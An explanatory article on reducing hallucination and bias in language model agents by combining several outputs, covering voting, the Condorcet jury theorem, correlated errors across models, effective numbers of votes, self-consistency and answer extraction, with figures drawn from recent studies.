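# Reducing hallucination and bias in language model agents by combining several outputs

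## Hallucination, bias and the reasons for combining outputs

Language models state false things in fluent prose, and some of their answers are consistently biased in one direction. Developers can make models more reliable by combining several outputs. They collect answers from one model or many, then take a vote, measure how far the answers differ, or have another model merge them. The idea is much older than language models. Surveyors average repeated measurements, and courts use juries for a similar reason. Combining outputs reduces some kinds of error substantially but has little effect on others.

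A language model is a program that continues text. For any passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Because the choices are random, the same question can produce a different answer on every run, and each run is one sample from the model. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model's output may be a web search, a command or an email, which the surrounding software carries out before returning the result to the model for the next step. A false statement from an agent can therefore mislead a reader, as it would in a chat, and also become the basis for every later step.

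Each model or repeated sample is a *member*. An *ensemble* consists of the members and the rule that combines their outputs into one.

### Hallucination and two kinds of bias

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the given sources do not support. The second kind matters mostly in summaries and research, where a true sentence is still a hallucination if the source document does not support it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Made-up names are just as common. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the acronym PGGB as "Post Graduate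 Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

"Bias" has two senses, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. In statistics, it means systematic error, which recurs in the same direction when the question is repeated. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, weighing yourself ten times does not correct the error. Kalai and colleagues found a similar error when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten independent trials.

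The other sense is social bias, a systematic lean in outputs for or against a group of people or a political side. For example, a hiring assistant might rate the same CV a little lower when the name at the top is a woman's. Any one low score might have an innocent explanation, so the lean only becomes visible across many pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. That makes social bias harder to notice than a miscounted letter, though it also recurs from run to run.

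### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one for each stage of building a model. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. In post-training, they use further examples and feedback to turn this base model into an assistant.

Pretraining pushes a model to match the statistics of its text, and the text contains many facts with no pattern behind them. Nothing about a person's name helps to predict a birthday. A model that has absorbed the form of such sentences will still put a date after "was born on", whether or not the training text settled which date. To make this precise, the paper links writing to a simpler task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, given an even mix of the two. Any base model can do this sorting if one labels as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The paper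 then proves that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with actual frequencies at that threshold. For birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Ordinary pretraining also tends to make δ small. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false ones when it writes.

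A more concrete consequence is that the share of facts appearing only once in the training text can be used to estimate a base model's minimum error rate. Alan Turing argued that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training has moved models only partly in that direction, which the second part of the explanation attributes to how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so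 developers who tune models to do well on these tests are tuning them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess that is less than 90% likely to be right has a negative expected score.

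*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, gives figures that show how accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would put the older model first. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison illustrates the incentive argument but doesn't prove it. The result about pretraining is proved, but only for an idealised base model that learns from error-free text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, kept both parts of the explanation.

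### How often current models guess

Guessing is still common, but its frequency varies widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark asks factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the setting that allows the most reasoning. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

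Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The 59% is therefore not the share of all answers that are false. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the remaining 52%, and it gave wrong answers to about 2% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than Gemini 4 Argon did and over half of the questions it failed to get right.

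The rates can also fall fast. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The range from 4% to 59% among leading models fits the view that much of the guessing comes from how developers train and grade models, and is not a fixed property of the technology. Choosing a different model may therefore reduce hallucination more than any way of combining outputs, and an ensemble should have to beat that alternative. Giving the model a search engine helps but does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no answer.

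### Random and systematic error

Whether several outputs are better than one depends on how much their errors vary from one output to the next. Suppose a river is 500 km long, but a widely copied web page gives 520, and every member has learned the wrong figure. Four members answer 530, 495, 545 and 518. Each answer contains the shared error of +20 and a random error (+10, −25, +25 and −2). The average is 522. Averaging reduces the random error from a typical size of about 15 km to 2 km, because the overshoots and undershoots largely cancel, but it leaves the shared error of 20 km unchanged.

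In general, if the shared error is *b* and the random parts are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over *n* members is

b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as the number of members grows. With *b* and σ both at 20 km, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 28 km for one member, 22 km for four and 20.4 km for twenty-five. Even a thousand members would not bring it below 20 km. They would agree closely on a wrong figure, which may be worse than visible disagreement, because readers tend to take agreement as evidence that an answer is right.

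Voting works in much the same way for answers that cannot be averaged, such as names or multiple-choice letters. The birthday question produced scattered guesses, and that scatter is a warning. The answers to the letter-count question did not scatter in any useful way. A vote over those ten trials would have returned 2 or 3, and more trials like them would not have corrected it. Voting can even increase the error rate. If a model gives one particular wrong answer on 60% of runs and the right one on 40%, a majority vote is wrong 68% of the time with five runs and about 98% of the time with 101 runs.

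Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, identify this as the weak point of methods that sample one model repeatedly. When the model hallucinates consistently, the wrong answer wins the vote and the agreement looks like confidence. They suspect that stronger models are more prone to this because their mistakes are less random. They therefore combine models with different training data and designs, hoping that the others will outvote an error that one model makes consistently. In the letter-counting example, DeepSeek-R1, a sibling model that reasons step by step, could help correct DeepSeek-V3 because it spells the word out and counts reliably. But Kalai and colleagues also tried Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. One plausible reason is that current models receive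 text as tokens, with "DEEPSEEK" split into D, EEP, SEE and K, so they share a difficulty with single letters.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classical argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of which is right. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

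With three members, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- exactly two right: 3 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.384

The factor of three is there because any of the three members could be the one that is wrong. The sum is 0.896, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the error rate falls from 20% for a single member to 10.4% for three. With five such members the majority would be right 94.2% of the time, and with nine about 98%.

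Both conditions matter. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding members drives the figure towards zero. Average accuracy above one half is also not enough, because a member that is right 80% of the time overall may be well below one half on some kinds of question, and voting on those will reinforce the mistake.

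Independence is the harder condition to meet. It requires that one member getting a question wrong does not change the chance that another gets it wrong. If all three members failed on the same fifth of the questions, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as each member alone. Real models fall between independence and this complete overlap, and they may not be close to independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent voters.

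### Ways of combining outputs

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer, even if no more than half the members give it. A second approach groups the answers by meaning, measures how widely they spread, and treats a wide spread as a sign of possible hallucination. Longer texts can be combined through consolidation, in which another model call, the consolidator, reads the outputs and writes one new text from them. In discussion, the members read one another's answers and may revise their own before the system settles on a final one.

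## Choosing models whose errors differ

A builder must first choose between sampling one model repeatedly and using different models. Repeated sampling is simpler because the builder deals with one supplier and maintains one prompt, and no weaker model can make the vote less accurate. Different models take more work to set up, and some will be weaker than others, but when one model makes the same mistake every time, the others may not.

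Such mistakes can be very stable. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, took nine questions from a reading test, removed the passages that contained the answers, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with its three options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. On one of these, it still favoured that option when Bradley deleted the question and left only the options. The test was harsh, though, because the model could not see the passages.

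Anyone who does sample a single model should draw every answer separately, using a fresh seed for each call at no extra cost. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable links between questions when one model's answers were independent draws. When a whole pass over the test used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, groups of questions tended to come out right or wrong together.

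### Measuring whether two models fail together

Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model is wrong on 20, both are wrong on 12, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. Their *agreement when both are wrong* is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

The other common measure is the correlation between the models' right/wrong records. Each model gets a 1 for every question it misses and a 0 for the rest. With error rates e₁ and e₂,

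correlation = (share both wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

which here is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and models that miss exactly the same questions would score 1.

The correlation does not reflect which wrong answers the models give, and the agreement rate does not reflect how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) multiplies the two. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 28 questions, both are wrong on 12 of those, and their wrong answers match on 9 of the 12. So on 9 of the 28 questions, about 32%, both models make the same error and comparing their answers would not reveal it. On the other 68% the answers differ, which is at least a warning.

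Raw agreement over all questions is a poor measure of whether models make the same errors, because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions; at 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "observed" is the models' actual agreement and "expected" is the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. The paper refines this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, where available.

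On multiple-choice tests, models' errors can also reflect a preference for certain answer letters. Across 24 models, Ali found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors after overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. One very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for most of it, but shuffling the options before comparing models' errors is an easy precaution.

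### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It covers the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 12.7% agreement, since most questions had ten options. On Helm, where every question had four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

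Some pairs of models were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An ensemble containing both would have gained almost nothing from the second.

To see which pairs of models are most alike, they ran a regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face list, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to how often two models agreed when both were wrong, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where architectures were often secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more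 often, compared with 5 points on the Hugging Face list. The measured characteristics explained 34% of the variation between pairs on one leaderboard and 61% on the other. Choosing a second model from a different company therefore gives only weak assurance that its errors will differ, especially if both models are accurate.

The chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. Good tests include wrong options that appeal to someone who has understood only part of the problem, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer these. Some of the agreement could therefore come from how people write tests. It is still a problem for anyone building an agent, because real questions also have tempting wrong answers, and voting fails on them too.

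Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where shared errors can harm applicants. Twenty models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. In the simulated job market, each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random from the twenty, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor fits for the job, but applicants rejected by one firm could not rely on another firm's model to rank them differently.

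In a second version of the simulation, each firm could hire one person. When all the firms used the same model, they did worst at hiring the applicants that people had rated highest. They did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their individual accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the group, the more its members' mistakes overlapped beyond chance. Both studies used models that are now about two years old, so their exact figures will not apply to current ones.

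Similarity also matters when an ensemble uses a model to grade or choose between outputs, because a judge will tend to accept mistakes that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. Across all nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, even after the researchers controlled for the candidate's accuracy.

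### Similar wording is weaker evidence

For tasks with no single right answer, a builder may want several models for their range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is identical. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Repeated samples from one model were no more varied, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

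The effect is smaller than these numbers suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study's baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.1 because they share no topic. Two responses that offer different ideas for the same prompt score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs in the original study, so the rate is still two to three times this stricter baseline. It is unknown whether people's answers would vary more, because neither team has a usable set of human answers. Human writers also favour "time is a river", the metaphor that most of the models settled on.

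Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt helps somewhat. For example, telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 34%, but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. These findings don't bear directly on factual errors. Two models can phrase things alike but fail on different questions, or phrase things differently but fail on the same ones, so a builder who wants models that correct one another has to compare their mistakes.

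### The effective number of votes

Pairwise correlations become more useful when one number sums them up for the whole ensemble. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/n. If *k* votes have a mean correlation *r*, the variance of their average is instead σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

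With no correlation this is *k*, and with a correlation of 1 it is 1, however many members there are. As *k* grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

Kohli applied the formula to the nine-model panel, whose members judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation was 0.391, so

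9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges can provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.95, and four more add less than a quarter of a vote in total.

Kohli then compared the panel's majority vote with its most accurate member on this test (MNLI), two related tests, and RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. The last column shows how the vote would have done in a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but made errors independently of the others.

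| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel came out ahead only once, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Its unanimous verdicts on MNLI were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI result only to 72.2%. Dropping a judge often helped more. Six of the nine removals improved accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely tracked those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, added 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.456.

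There are two reasons to read the table with care. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge, which a builder without labelled questions cannot do. Many items are also ambiguous by design, so a "wrong" answer is sometimes one that a minority of people would give. People are not fully independent on such items either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models.

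A much larger panel adds little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same three sentence tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on the purpose. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion as closely as between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people would.

Earlier evidence for panels had looked much stronger. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere had GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R vote on whether answers to factual questions were correct. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On three question sets, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867. GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 and cost more than seven times as much.

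Kohli reconciles the two results by describing this as a comparison with the average judge, which a panel naturally beats. That isn't quite right, because Verga and colleagues also report each member's results separately. The best member on each set scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was slightly ahead twice and slightly behind once. Its lead was clearer in ranking chatbots, where its correlation with the public's ranking was 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its first score from 0.627 to 0.725.

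The results of the two studies therefore differ less than their titles suggest. On most of these tests the panel performed close to its best member, sometimes slightly better and sometimes much worse. A panel does protect against picking a bad judge. Haiku was the best member on two of Cohere's question sets and Command R on the other, and someone with no labelled data would not have known which to use.

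### Why models make the same mistakes

The usual explanation for shared errors is that models learn from the same web pages. This is plausible, but the evidence is almost entirely indirect because developers rarely disclose their training data. Researchers can see only the company's name, the outputs, and sometimes the architecture.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models from competing companies answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they over- and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a bias in their common training material. That may well be the cause, but similar tuning or an error in the reference figures could produce the same pattern, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

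Models' forecasting errors can also be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar tuning and similar architecture as causes but doesn't test any of them. Some of the correlation also comes from the measure itself, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

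Models may also make similar errors because developers sometimes train one model on text written by another, which could pass on its mistakes along with its style. Jiang and colleagues list this as a possible cause of similar responses, and Tieman and Markou offer it as an intuition. Text-unicorn and Palmyra make nearly identical errors, as one would expect if they had some such hidden link, but we can't tell from the errors which kind of link it is. Practically all pairs of models agree more than chance, so training on other models' text can't be the only reason for similarity in general unless the practice is very widespread.

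There is slightly more evidence about tuning and architecture. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions than among base models. Similar tuning may explain this, but the two groups also differ in other ways. They also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that nearly all language models use, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors diverge. The company and architecture effects in the regression by Kim and colleagues are similarly hard to interpret, because models from one company tend to share data, tuning and engineers. Isolating the effect of training data would require training otherwise identical models on texts with known amounts of overlap, which none of these studies did.

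A simpler explanation is that some questions may be hard for everyone, so models fail on them together without having anything else in common. Kohli tested this by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulating judges that erred independently within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Goel and colleagues likewise saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions. However, questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, as the letter-counting example shows, and Kohli's test would not count those questions as difficult even if every model failed them.

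Finally, models may appear to share an error because the test itself is faulty. Bradley examined the recorded answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got 160 of them wrong by the official key. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, but on six of those seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

This explains the extreme cases but probably not the rest. On most of the 160 questions, the models' answers were spread over several options, and every one of the 666 pairs of models matched on wrong answers more often than chance. Still, faulty answer keys could distort the trend for more accurate models to share more errors. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong, they account for at most a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to a fifth for a model that scores 90%. Strong models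 would then seem to share more errors even if they had not become more alike. Nobody has measured how much of the trend comes from faulty keys.

### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

Measuring errors directly takes labelled questions, which are expensive. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose diverse members without them. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well each pair of models' responses compressed together. If C(x) is the size in bytes of response *x* after compression, and *xy* is the two responses joined end to end, the distance is

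(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

When *y* largely repeats the phrasing of *x*, the joined text compresses to little more than the compressed size of *x* alone, so the distance is close to zero. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response in random order and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions did not predict. The remainder reflects how the two models order and structure their text.

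They then checked whether this score predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. After controlling for the models' accuracy and the similarity of meaning in their responses, they found a modest effect. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.216. The correlation weakened to between −0.106 and −0.128 when the researchers measured meaning with better embeddings, and it also depended on the compression program. Difference in meaning alone, the kind of diversity that the Hivemind study measured, predicted shared errors weakly or not at all.

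Tieman and Markou used their diversity score to select the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model ensembles, and compared them with other ensembles of similar accuracy. Under a majority vote, the diverse ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other ensembles, and 72.4 correct answers compared with 71.6. This small gain disappeared when four of the five models had to agree. The diverse ensembles then answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they did answer. The comparison was only between ensembles, so it does not show whether either kind would beat the best single model.

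### Weighing strength against diversity

A weaker model can improve a vote if it fails on different questions and is not too much weaker. For example, suppose three models answer two-option questions correctly 85%, 85% and 80% of the time. If the two strongest always give the same answer, they decide every vote, and the ensemble is right 85% of the time, no better than either alone. If one of them is replaced with a model that is right 75% of the time, and all three models now err independently, the majority is right 89.75% of the time. With a replacement that is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The replacement needs to be right just under 59% of the time to match the original ensemble, and this threshold would be higher for real models because their errors are never fully independent.

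Li and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed at most two replacements. On all four datasets, the best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and measured diversity by 25% to 56%. The benefit came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. These had ranked in the top six for accuracy, while their replacements had ranked between 15th and 32nd.

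For a builder with some labelled questions, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect questions from the real task, with answers that someone has checked, and set half of them aside. About 200 were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes in Kohli's data. Comparing accuracies takes more, because a score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of almost three points.
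2. Run every candidate on the first half, with the options shuffled if there are any. Note the most accurate model, since this is the baseline to beat, and draw several samples from it as a rival ensemble.
3. Look up every question on which nearly all candidates give the same wrong answer, and correct the key where the candidates turn out to be right.
4. For each pair, calculate the correlation of the right/wrong records and the agreement when both are wrong. Treat a pair with nearly identical errors as one model, whatever the names on the label.
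5. Start from the three or five most accurate models. Try replacing one or two of those that overlap most with the others, and keep a replacement only if the vote itself becomes more accurate. A higher effective number of votes is not a sufficient reason, because a model that guesses at random would raise it too.
6. Compare the result with the best single model and with its repeated samples on the half set aside. Choosing among many combinations favours lucky ones, so the gain will usually shrink at this stage. If it disappears, use the single model.

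Without labelled questions, the compression score can help choose between candidates of similar strength, and published benchmark results roughly show which candidates those are. Company names are the weakest guide to whether models' errors differ. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

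## Voting on short answers

When answers are short enough to compare, such as a number, a name or an option letter, software can combine them by counting. A basic vote has five steps.

1. Put the same question to each member separately, without showing it the other answers.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply. Asking for it on a last line with fixed wording makes this easier.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, so that "1,200", "1200 km" and "1.2 thousand kilometres" count as one.
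4. Count one vote per member. A reply with no recognisable answer gets no vote, but keep a record of how many there are.
5. Break ties with a rule chosen in advance, such as following the member that did best on the test questions.

Ties are common enough for the tie-breaking rule to matter. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), alphabetical order settled 321 of 3,240 majority votes (9.9%). This rule favours option A on a multiple-choice test, and with the labels "hire" and "reject" it would settle every tie in favour of hiring.

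Extraction faults are harder to notice. Suppose three members choose C and two choose B, but two of those who chose C also explain why B is wrong. An extractor that takes the last capital letter in each reply may record B for both, turning a 3–2 win for C into a 4–1 win for B. Careful replies are most likely to discuss the most tempting wrong option, so these faults may not cancel out. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a last-capital-letter rule put three baseline methods below 25% on four-option questions, worse than random guessing. The researchers replaced it with a parser that looks first for a bolded letter, then for the words "answer is X", and only later for a letter standing alone. When a reply gave its choice only in prose, a small model read it and returned either a letter or "NONE".

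The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026) first removes the model's reasoning block, then gives priority to an explicit final answer near the end. If no pattern matches, it returns "invalid". Its tests check that a passing "yes" or "no" in an explanation is not counted as an answer. An early version was too narrow to recognize answers such as "A: Yes", so the team corrected the rule and rescored the affected replies. They didn't need to run the models again because they had stored the raw text.

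The rate of failed extractions depends on both the model and the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to a school science test, but on 25.2% of its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For one very small model, the failure rate was above 90% on several tests. An ensemble that includes a model with frequent extraction failures counts fewer votes than its builder expects, possibly on the hardest questions.

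### Voting over samples of one model

Voting over repeated samples became popular through self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model reasons through a question several times at a temperature above zero, and software discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. The hope is that different lines of reasoning will lead to the same right answer, while mistakes will lead to different wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% with one sample to 74.4% with 40.

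If mistakes scatter enough, the vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition as a "truth margin":

margin = p − κ × (1 − p)

The margin is *p* − κ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of samples that are right and κ is the share of the wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. If 40% of samples are right and half the wrong ones agree, the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and a large enough vote will almost certainly be right. If 80% of the wrong ones agree, the margin is −0.08, and a large vote will almost certainly be wrong. Drawing more samples cannot make a negative margin positive, because neither *p* nor κ depends on the number of samples.

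Shen and Yao drew 20 samples per question and examined the questions where the vote failed. The wrong answers clustered more than they would have if chosen at random, and on many questions they were all the same. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning.

Such models differ in many ways, so this alone does not show that reasoning causes the concentration. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made a cleaner comparison using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. In the 8-billion-parameter version, tested on 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes.

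But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly cancelled out. On the mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting still helps reasoning models, but it removes fewer errors because they make fewer.

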